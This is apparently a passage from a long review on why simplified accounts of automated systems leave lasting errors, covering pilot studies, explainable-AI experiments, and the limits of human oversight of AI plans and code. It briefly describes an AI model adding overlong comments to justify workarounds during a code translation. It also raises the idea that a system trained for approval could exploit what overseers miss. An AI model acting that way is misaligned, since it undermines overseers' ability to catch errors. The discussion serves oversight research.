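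These are arguments with examples, not experiments. Hoffman and Woods also make a weaker claim than Spiro's group did. They say that everyone's knowledge is incomplete and somewhat simplified at any given time, which is hard to deny but doesn't imply that a first simplification blocks later learning. More usefully, they point out that errors can come from both the supervisor's simplified model of the machine and the designer's simplified model of the supervisor. A designer who assumes that pilots remember how every setting works may leave out a reminder that a pilot needs.

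### What pilots believed about their autopilot

In the 1980s airlines began to fly aircraft with a flight management system, a set of computers that can fly most of a route. Pilots can program the whole route on a keyboard, or they can dial a height, speed or heading into a separate panel. The system's mode determines how it reaches these targets. It also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches the chosen height, so the pilot has to know both the current mode and the next one.

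*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) combines three studies of how well airline pilots understood this system on the Boeing 737-300. The first was a survey of 887 pilots at one airline, 135 of whom replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they didn't understand. That share was 54% among pilots new to computerised cockpits and 11% among the 19 who had flown one before. Pilots with complaints may have been more likely to reply, so these shares could be too high for the airline as a whole.

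The survey also asked for examples. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they didn't change the figure in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. After the pilots worked out what was wrong and started the descent, the aircraft dropped at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

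In the second study, Sarter watched ten crews learn to fly the aircraft over 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures, which the course taught largely as recipes. In later sessions, most of their mistakes were about how parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles do during a normal take-off but be unable to work out what they would do if he had to abandon the take-off. Feltovich had found the same kind of inert knowledge in medical students.

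Pilots in both studies also thought of the keyboard and the panel as separate systems, although both control the same system and a height set on the panel can override the descent programmed on the keyboard. Treating interacting parts as independent is one of the forms of reductive bias that Spiro's group listed.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

For the third study, 20 pilots each flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had about 1,000 hours on average in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems from the earlier studies. During quiet periods, they also asked the pilots what they would do in situations there was no time to simulate.

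Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The table shows how they did on less routine ones.

| What the pilot needed to know | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| To abandon a take-off at 40 knots, switch off the automatic throttles | 16 left this out |
| The two main indications that appear on the display during take-off | 15 could not name both |
| The height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 15 could not give it, though 8 of them knew that it depended on height |
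| The three ways to leave the approach mode once the aircraft is following the runway's radio beams | 17 could not give all three, and 7 knew none |
| How the system controls speed in each of two kinds of programmed descent | 11 did not know for one kind, and 12 for the other |

The first of these could cause an accident. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles push the engines to take-off power. If the pilot pulls the levers back without switching the system off, they move forward again while he is trying to stop. When the researchers asked directly about the throttles, three of the 16 pilots realised what they had missed. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand.

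Some of these failures were gaps in knowledge, but others look more like misconceptions. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would turn the mode off, and five wrongly thought that choosing another vertical mode would. These pilots may have been applying a rule that holds for other modes. If air traffic control told them to turn away from another aircraft, they would waste time on actions that have no effect. One crew in the survey had been through something similar and ended up turning off all the automatic systems.

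During the descent, the researchers also disabled the glideslope signal, the beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

### Why ordinary flights did not reveal the gaps

Experience had removed some kinds of error but not others. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the groups differed clearly on only three of the flight's tasks. A pilot who forgets to activate a mode soon sees that the aircraft isn't doing what he wanted, but he could fly for years without having to abandon a take-off at 40 knots.

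Sarter and Woods suggest other reasons the gaps lasted. Pilots relied on a few familiar methods and avoided the modes they found confusing. When a situation became complicated, they could switch from the keyboard to the simpler panel, which kept the flight safe but taught them nothing about what had gone wrong. The displays also showed little of what the system was doing, so pilots could not easily learn by watching it.

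As a result, pilots probably overrated their understanding. One said after the simulated flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." The researchers found more problems, and more serious ones, than the surveys had led them to expect, particularly among experienced pilots. However, the surveys covered a different group of pilots from the 20 who flew the simulation. Asking those 20 to rate their knowledge before they flew would have been a firmer test.

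This fits the classroom research on several points. But the studies can't show that the recipes caused the gaps, because none included a group of pilots who had learned the system's overall structure first. Such pilots might also have forgotten the parts they never used.

### Whether to blame the training or the cockpit

Sarter and Woods blamed both. They wanted displays that made the system's present and future behaviour clear, and training that explained its overall structure and continued after pilots qualified.

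In a 1996 review, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what automation could do and how it behaved, according to the journalist David Learmount. The agency criticised ineffective training and the lack of official standards for cockpit design. Kathy Abbott of NASA, who helped to lead the review, said that pilots mostly learned the automation on the job and needed about a year of airline flying to become competent. Learmount adds that the agency cited the 1994 crash of a China Airlines Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, in which the pilot had struggled against the autopilot.

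Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, but Boeing did not cover it in pilots' manuals or training. One of these aircraft crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing guidance had made it harder for crews to respond. They also faulted the design for relying on a single sensor, and better training alone would not have made that design safe.

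### How complete and how accurate an explanation should be

Someone who uses an AI system usually gets less training than a pilot and depends more on the system's own explanations. The designer has to decide how far to simplify them. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguish two ways to simplify an explanation. Leaving out part of how the system works makes the explanation less complete, and describing the system as simpler than it is makes the explanation less sound.

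They tested this with a program that recommended songs. It chose artists by looking for people with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees (branching series of questions about features such as tempo and loudness). The soundest explanations showed examples of these trees, while the least sound replaced all 100 with a single question about one feature. Only the most complete explanations included a flow chart of the whole process.

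Seventeen people without a background in computer science each saw one of four versions while listening to up to eight recommended songs. After each song they said why they thought the program had chosen it. The researchers scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10, based on how many correct and incorrect statements the participant made.

People given explanations that were both sound and complete got three of the four highest scores. Those given sound but incomplete explanations were among the worst, apparently because they spent their time on the complicated trees and paid less attention to the rest. Complete but less sound explanations led to the second-highest average score, but also to the three lowest trust ratings. Some people could tell that loudness alone was unlikely to explain every choice.

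This result agrees with Spiro's concern about what simple accounts omit, and gives little support to the idea that less information is always easier to use. But each version had only four or five users. The scoring also favoured complete explanations, because people who had read more could make more correct statements. Nobody had to predict the program's next choice or catch a mistake, as a supervisor must.

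Even good explanations left some errors in place. Every participant had a full list of the information the program used, but each at some point assumed that it used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One woman read the list several times and still asked whether the program used the lyrics. People choose songs partly for the voice and the words, and the participants seem to have assumed that the program did too.

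### First impressions of an AI system

A user's first few minutes with an AI system can also shape her model of it. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, using a program that searched cooking videos for particular actions and foods. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as "carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four of the rules involved things the program recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples.

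All 110 students in the analysis worked through the same rules, but about half began with the program's strengths and the rest with its weaknesses. Within each group, about half also saw explanations, including the parts of the video the program had relied on.

Students who saw the program's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, although the order explained only about 6% of the variation between students. They also underestimated how well the program recognised the things it was good at. Students who saw the strengths first judged these abilities more accurately but relied on the program too much. Both groups had seen the same evidence by the end, so the first impression persisted despite at least some of the evidence against it.

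Fatigue or haste may also have contributed to the difference in mistakes, because the students who started with the weaknesses dealt with the hardest rules while they were fresh, and the others reached them later. The whole task took about 20 minutes, so fatigue is unlikely to explain everything, but the experiment can't rule it out.

Explanations did not reduce the number of mistakes or help students predict whether the program would match a new picture to a search. Students with and without explanations were both right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

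### Explanations from recent AI models

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, and many write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Companies often show users a summary of this reasoning instead of the full text. The summary simplifies reasoning that may itself be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested which kinds of explanation help people catch wrong answers. They recruited five groups of 25 people who had finished high school and showed each person eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had enough background to follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged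 correctly.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements overall | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% | 54% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% | 64% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% | 72% |

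Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and those who saw a summary accepted slightly fewer. Only people who saw the one-sided argument accepted more wrong answers, and the increase was just four percentage points.

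People were best at rejecting wrong answers when they saw the arguments for and against. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and a seven-point difference between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows more clearly that none of the explanations helped much. Even the best groups were right only 60% of the time, when guessing at random would get 50%.

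Summaries may be riskier for people who know a little, as supervisors with a simplified model do. Among participants who thought they could perhaps solve a problem with more time, those given a summary correctly judged 52% of answers, compared with 64% for those who saw both sides. For people who couldn't solve the problem at all, the two kinds of explanation were equally useful. This pattern needs a separate test because the researchers split the results in several ways.

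Every summary leaves something out, and readers have trouble noticing what is missing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people find flaws in a model's reasoning, and omissions were the hardest to detect. People who agreed with the model's conclusion also found fewer flaws and trusted it more. A supervisor who already likes a plan may therefore be the least likely to notice a missing step. However, the study found only an association, and it could also arise because people who miss a flaw are more inclined to agree with the conclusion.

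### Thinking one understands

Users are poor judges of which explanations help them. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people most often called the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. When people found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they understand may make people more likely to believe an answer, but they may also call reasoning helpful because they already believe the answer.

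*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. With the layout they most often chose as best for finding errors, participants reported an error in 20.8% of the correct examples, compared with 7.7% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The layout they liked best overall, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, had a false-alarm rate of 19.2%. A false alarm is less dangerous than a missed error, but a supervisor who raises many will waste time and may stop taking her own doubts seriously.

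Psychologists knew about this kind of overconfidence long before language models. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Michael Chromik and colleagues reported a similar drop in 2021 among people who had studied explanations of an AI system's decisions.

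The pilots who had never thought about abandoning a take-off at 40 knots learned what they didn't know in much the same way, when somebody asked them a specific question. Asking supervisors to explain or predict what a system will do is therefore more informative than asking whether they understand it, and may also make them more cautious.

### When the system changes

An AI system can change after a user has learned how it works, and she may not notice that her model of it is now wrong. The pilots had a mild version of this problem. Their airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software, which required different formats for the same entry. Pilots made 54 reports about entering data, mostly because the computer had rejected something that another version would have accepted. They got an error message, even if it didn't help them find the right format,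 but a user may get no message when an AI system changes how it makes decisions.

Users can also keep an old model despite evidence against it. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study in which Joe Tullio and colleagues examined a program that predicted when office workers would be available. When the program did something users couldn't explain with their existing model, they often tried to fit the new evidence into it.

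In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updating an AI system. People repeatedly decided whether to accept the system's recommendations, and so learned when it made mistakes. The researchers then replaced it with a more accurate system. If the new system made mistakes in cases where the old one had been reliable, the person and the system together could do worse than before. The task was simple and artificial, and an experiment with a current language model would have to allow for much less regular errors.

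Researchers know little about how users' mental models develop over months. Kulesza's, Nourani's and Palod's teams each tested people in a single session lasting about 20 minutes to two hours. Their results show how people form a first model, but not whether it becomes entrenched. Most pilots in the simulator had long experience, but Sarter and Woods compared different pilots at one time and did not follow the same ones as they gained experience. Sarter watched four of the ten crews in training more than once, but only during a course.

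### When a simple model is enough

A supervisor still doesn't have to understand everything about the machine. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* argues that pilots need to know where the automation gets its information, what it controls and what targets it is pursuing, and that they have to keep that knowledge up to date during the flight. They don't need to know the engineering behind it.

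The simulator results are compatible with this view. A pilot could have avoided the most dangerous error by remembering one sentence, that below 64 knots the throttles will advance again unless he switches them off. He didn't need to know how the computer calculates engine power. The pilots were mostly missing a few facts about when the system behaves unexpectedly, which a short account could have included.

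Simple accounts also have some support from experiments. In another 2019 paper, Bansal's group found that people worked better with an AI system if a simple rule described when it would be wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that people were better at predicting a model's estimates of apartment prices when the model used only a few features and they could see how it worked. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because the extra details distracted them.

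An explanation can draw attention to possible errors without becoming much longer. Students who encountered the video program's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes, and seeing arguments against an answer may have helped Palod's participants reject it when it was wrong. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanations contained inconsistencies or when it gave sources.

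Too much emphasis on failure also has a drawback, because the students who saw the program's weaknesses first undervalued what it did well. Another 2025 study, by Jessica Bo and colleagues, found that measures to reduce overreliance on language models did not make people better at choosing when to rely on them. A general warning that a system makes mistakes could have the same result, because it gives a supervisor no way to tell a bad answer from a good one. With a specific limit, such as the 64-knot rule, she knows when to act differently.

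She also has to remember the limit when she needs it, perhaps years after her training. Warnings may fade, as Spiro's group thought, and pilots mostly lacked knowledge about events they rarely encountered. Sarter and Woods therefore recommended that even experienced pilots keep practising unusual situations, so they could discover errors in their models without putting passengers at risk.

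## What the findings predict for overseers of AI plans

Researchers have not yet tested whether simplified accounts of an AI system's plans leave overseers with lasting errors, so any prediction has to come from studies of medical students, pilots and people in short experiments. A pilot usually chooses the route that the autopilot flies, but an overseer may have to approve a plan that the AI system devised itself, with time to check only a small part of it.

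### Work that no one person reads in full

The problem is clearest in software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the translation of Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic's AI model Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote around 1,300 lines a minute.

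Sumner read a lot of the new code but relied mainly on other checks. For each piece of work, two more copies of Claude looked for reasons why it was wrong, and Bun's existing tests made about a million separate checks on the result. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the instructions that had produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and the new version corrects 128 bugs in the old one. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

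Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an "assert" command checks that something is true, and the program always runs the code inside it. Rust leaves the similar command out of the release version, which is the one users receive. One of these commands contained a step that the program needed, so a feature worked in the developers' version but sometimes failed in the release version. Someone who thinks of Rust as Zig with different spelling would understand most lines correctly but misread that one. There is no evidence that Sumner thought this way, but the fault shows how a useful simplification can fail on code that looks ordinary.

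People who review AI's work also have less time for each piece. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of pull requests, or proposed changes to its programs. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many as in early 2025 and labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. It had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

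| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, so the researchers found no sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet. An approval without a comment may also follow a careful reading, so the table can't show how well people understood what they approved.

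*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve every action of an AI system that plans and acts over a long task. The overseer therefore has to work from a shorter account of the system's actions.

### Where overseers are likely to go wrong

An overseer could pass a test on the simplified account and still misjudge an unfamiliar plan. This is one of the better-supported predictions, because medical students' success on memory tests and pilots' success on routine flights poorly predicted how they handled harder tasks. However, neither study compared simplified training with fuller training. A company that tests its overseers only on plans like those in their course would learn little about how they would handle a new kind of plan.

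The overseer's mistakes should also cluster where parts of the plan affect one another. This prediction has the most evidence, since medical students, pilots and beginners with electric circuits all tended to treat connected things as separate. However, everyone finds connections hard to understand, so a cluster of mistakes there wouldn't prove that the simplified account she learned caused them. The evidence would be more convincing if overseers who had learned different simplifications made different mistakes and were confident about them.

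The prediction that overseers will forget the warnings attached to a simplified account has much weaker support, because it rests mainly on an observation that Spiro's group made about analogies without giving figures. Repeating the warning with every plan might help, but overseers could stop reading it.

When part of a plan looks odd, the overseer may find a reason to accept it. Researchers have seen many people explain away evidence in this way, but they haven't shown that this is why wrong beliefs last. An AI system may also supply the reason for her. During the translation of Bun, Claude began adding what Sumner calls "suspiciously long" comments to explain its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. An overseer could follow a similar rule without judging each justification, but she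 would also reject some sound work.

Time pressure may bring back the simple model even in an overseer who has learned a better one. The evidence is limited to small effects in laboratory studies, and nobody has measured them in overseers. Reviewers do face time pressure, though. At the company He and colleagues studied, a typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled.

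Overseers who took the same course may make the same mistakes, so asking several of them may not help. If someone had asked one of the medical students in Spiro's study why hearts fail, they would have heard the overstretching error 64% of the time. If they had asked three and taken the majority answer, the figure would have been 72%, because a majority vote makes an error more likely when most of the people who could be asked share it.

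It is less certain that training would give most overseers the same error. In a loose parallel, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. People who took the same course would still differ in many other ways, so they would probably overlap less than AI models do.

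### Three safeguards with one shared fault

A small calculation shows how much damage one of these errors could do. Suppose that an AI system plans to reroute electricity during a storm, and the plan includes three safeguards against overheating a power line. One cuts the current, another sends it along a different line, and the third alerts an engineer. Each fails 10% of the time. The overseer's course taught her that safeguards are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. She therefore calculates the chance that all three will fail as

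0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%, and approves the plan.

In fact, all three safeguards depend on the same temperature sensor, which is broken 5% of the time. When it is broken, they all fail. When it works, each still fails about 5.3% of the time for reasons of its own, which brings its total to 10%. The true chance that all three fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, which is 50 times her estimate.

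She could test each safeguard thoroughly and never discover this, as the first row of the table shows.

| What the overseer measures | If the safeguards were independent | With the shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| How often each one fails | 10% | 10% |
| How often the first two both fail | 1% | 5.3% |
| How often the second fails when the first has failed | 10% | 53% |
| How often all three fail | 0.1% | 5% |
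| How often all four fail, if she adds another that uses the sensor | 0.01% | 5% |

She could easily find the error by checking 20 cases where the first safeguard had failed. She would expect the second to have failed in two of them, but would find that it had failed in about ten. Her training, however, gave her no reason to check. If she was still worried, she might add a fourth safeguard, which would increase her confidence without making the plan safer.

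Researchers have raised the same concern about AI safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that ten safety techniques protect no better than one if they always fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this to software that AI models write, defend and test. Models with a common origin tend to miss the same flaws. Reviewers with a common origin can still be useful, since Sumner's AI reviewers caught many bugs even though they were copies of the model that wrote the code. They saw the changed code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, which removed one source of shared error.

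### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the closest direct experiment on whether people can learn ideas from a system that is better than they are. It used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human.

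The researchers first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that separated the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. To find which concepts were teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples and checked whether it improved on new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates because patterns from human games could describe them about as well.

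Four grandmasters who had each held a world championship title tried to solve a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts, which they found "difficult to label" without oversimplifying. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
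|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error calculated from its own counts is at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, though much less certain. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

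One puzzle shows why the usual principles were not enough. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could give up its queen, the most valuable piece, and still have the better position. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose the game. A player who judged each move separately would probably have rejected both the detour and the sacrifice.

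The experiment gives some reason for optimism, but it did not test the risk from simplified accounts, because the grandmasters learned from full examples. They also already knew a great deal about chess, and the researchers could choose which concepts to teach, whereas an overseer has to judge whatever plan arrives. Even so, the grandmasters didn't always use an idea they had learned. *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a more familiar one.

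Most importantly, the grandmasters never had to decide whether AlphaZero was wrong, since its move was always the right answer. An overseer who learns to think like the system may get better at following its plans but not at catching its mistakes. The grandmasters also attempted the final puzzles without a long delay and didn't have to combine several new concepts, so the results can't show whether the learning would last or help with a more complicated plan.

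### The case for teaching people new concepts

Some researchers think people should learn an AI system's concepts directly instead of relying on familiar comparisons. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that this requires new words, because people and AI systems sort the world differently. For example, researchers found a part of a language model that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name can mislead people, much as the word "compliance" misled medical students, because it suggests that the model has the human idea of sentiment when the match is only partial.

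Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim created new words for a language model by adding each word to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent that word. They used new words to control how long or how varied the model's answers were. They also made a word for the model's own idea of a good answer, so that people could study that idea.

One objection is that people could describe any new concept with a longer combination of ordinary words. The researchers accept this, but compare it to talking about houses without the word "house". Another objection is that AI systems will come to share human concepts as they improve. The researchers reply that systems with abilities beyond ours are likely to have more concepts we lack. Some evidence from chess supports this reply. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a model that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual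 Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. The early stages of the model's calculations represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the later stages.

New words should prevent errors that come from the everyday meaning of old ones. They are less likely to prevent the error about safeguards, because a person can learn two new concepts correctly and still overlook how they affect each other. Any word is also a simplification, because it has to leave out detail to be useful in many situations.

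Describing the new concepts to people is also difficult. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their new words in plain language, then tested each explanation by giving it to a model in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations worked even though people could see no connection between the words and the behaviour. An explanation can therefore pass this test without teaching a person anything.

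In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the AI system act as a teacher, tracking what a person knows and misunderstands and adapting its explanations during a conversation. For example, a chess program could find out which ideas a player was ready to learn and then set puzzles to teach them. If this worked for overseers, the system could correct an overseer's wrong mental model before it became entrenched.

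However, the researchers warn that such conversations may leave out important behaviour, and that the method is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. Overseers matter most in those situations. The researchers suggest, as an idea for future work, questioning a model while altering its internal workings to see whether its explanations still fit the evidence.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn from machines. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Stephen Muggleton and colleagues found in 2018 that people who couldn't reliably work out a rule from examples could apply it to new cases after reading a definition that a program had learned. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Go players improved after AI programs surpassed them. But Go players can study thousands of games and see who won each one, which gives them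 far better feedback than most overseers get.

A more recent trial had disappointing results. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a faulty part in an electric circuit in as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that rules out about half the remaining possibilities, whatever the result. The researchers then tested whether people could use the same strategy to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

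Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned through practice with feedback, 62 also read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. AI judges had rated the model-written explanations higher than templates that experts wrote for earlier studies, so the judges' ratings were a poor guide to what would help people learn.

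The short expert explanations may have helped some people. Among the 56 participants who did best on their first problem, those who read them scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who only practised. The model-written explanations gave no such advantage. Ai and colleagues suggest that these were too long and complicated for the task, which fits cognitive load theory. However, they found this pattern only after dividing the results into smaller groups. The models they used were also released by early 2025, and newer ones might write better explanations.

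### How overseers differ from medical students

An overseer has an advantage over a medical student studying heart failure, because she can ask the system about any part of its plan. But she has to know what to ask. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025), a theoretical economics paper, shows that in its model a person who knows more concepts can design more informative experiments. An overseer who has never heard of shared faults is unlikely to ask what the three safeguards have in common.

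The overseer may also need to know only when to stop the system, which takes much less knowledge than following the whole plan. Sumner could see that a test had failed without understanding every translated line. But Bun had a working original to compare with the translation. A plan for an unusual storm has no earlier version that shows what should happen, so the overseer may have no equally clear signal to stop the system.

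People may also find it hard to stick to this smaller job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who were supposed to oversee an AI exam grader mostly started grading the exams themselves. Some later suggested concentrating on cases where the system was likely to be weak, such as unusual answers or tests with zero marks. Redoing the work is impossible when a system writes a million lines of code, and concentrating on weak cases works only if the overseer knows the system's weaknesses.

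Medical students use the same model of the heart for years, while an overseer may get a new simplified account with every plan. She might forget each account before it becomes entrenched. The lasting errors would then be general assumptions she brings to every plan, such as the belief that safeguards fail independently. Teachers could correct that assumption in advance, because they already know how to explain shared faults.

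Errors about a plan are much harder to correct when nobody fully understands the plan. Spiro's group could recognise the students' mistakes because physiologists had a better explanation of heart failure. Whoever writes a refutation text also needs to know the right answer. There may be no expert who fully understands a new AI plan, and the overseer may learn that she was wrong only when the plan fails. A system trained to win overseers' approval may also come to exploit whatever they tend to miss.

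### A trial that could decide the question

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, call for more attention to how people learn when they work with AI. A trial of overseer training could start with an invented power network, simulated on a computer, so that no participant would have an earlier model of it. Because the researchers would write the network's rules, they would know which plans were flawed. They would randomly assign people to one of three introductory courses of equal length:

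- **Simplified:** people learn a single analogy with a road network, along with warnings about its limits.
- **Graded:** people learn a series of models, each of which adds something to the one before without contradicting it.
- **Multi-view:** people learn several representations and work through varied cases from the beginning.

All three groups would then study the same full account of the network, so any later difference between them would come from how they had started.

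The participants would judge new plans immediately after training and again one and six months later. Some plans would be sound, some would have ordinary flaws, and others would have flaws that the road analogy hides, such as safeguards with a shared fault. The researchers would need to count both the flawed plans people approved and the sound plans they rejected, since someone who rejected everything would catch every flaw. They could also randomly vary how much time participants had and whether participants could question the system. Asking participants for their reasons and confidence would help separate misconceptions from gaps in knowledge.

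If Spiro's group is right, people who take the simplified course will score well on ordinary plans but approve more of the plans where the analogy fails, even after six months. Cognitive load theory predicts that the multi-view course will overwhelm beginners, and White and Frederiksen's work suggests that the graded course will do best. If people from the simplified course do worse only when rushed, they have probably learned the full account but still have to suppress the analogy. If all three groups do equally well, the model people learn first matters less than the teaching that follows it.

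Such a trial would have to be larger than most of the earlier experiments. Suppose that people from the simplified course reject half of the plans that break the analogy, and a better course raises this to 65%. Suppose also that each person judges ten of these plans, and that each person's answers are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2). The researchers would then need about 62 people in each group at the final test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, after allowing for three comparisons between groups. If a third of the participants dropped out over the six months, the trial would have to start with about 95 in each group, or 285 in all.
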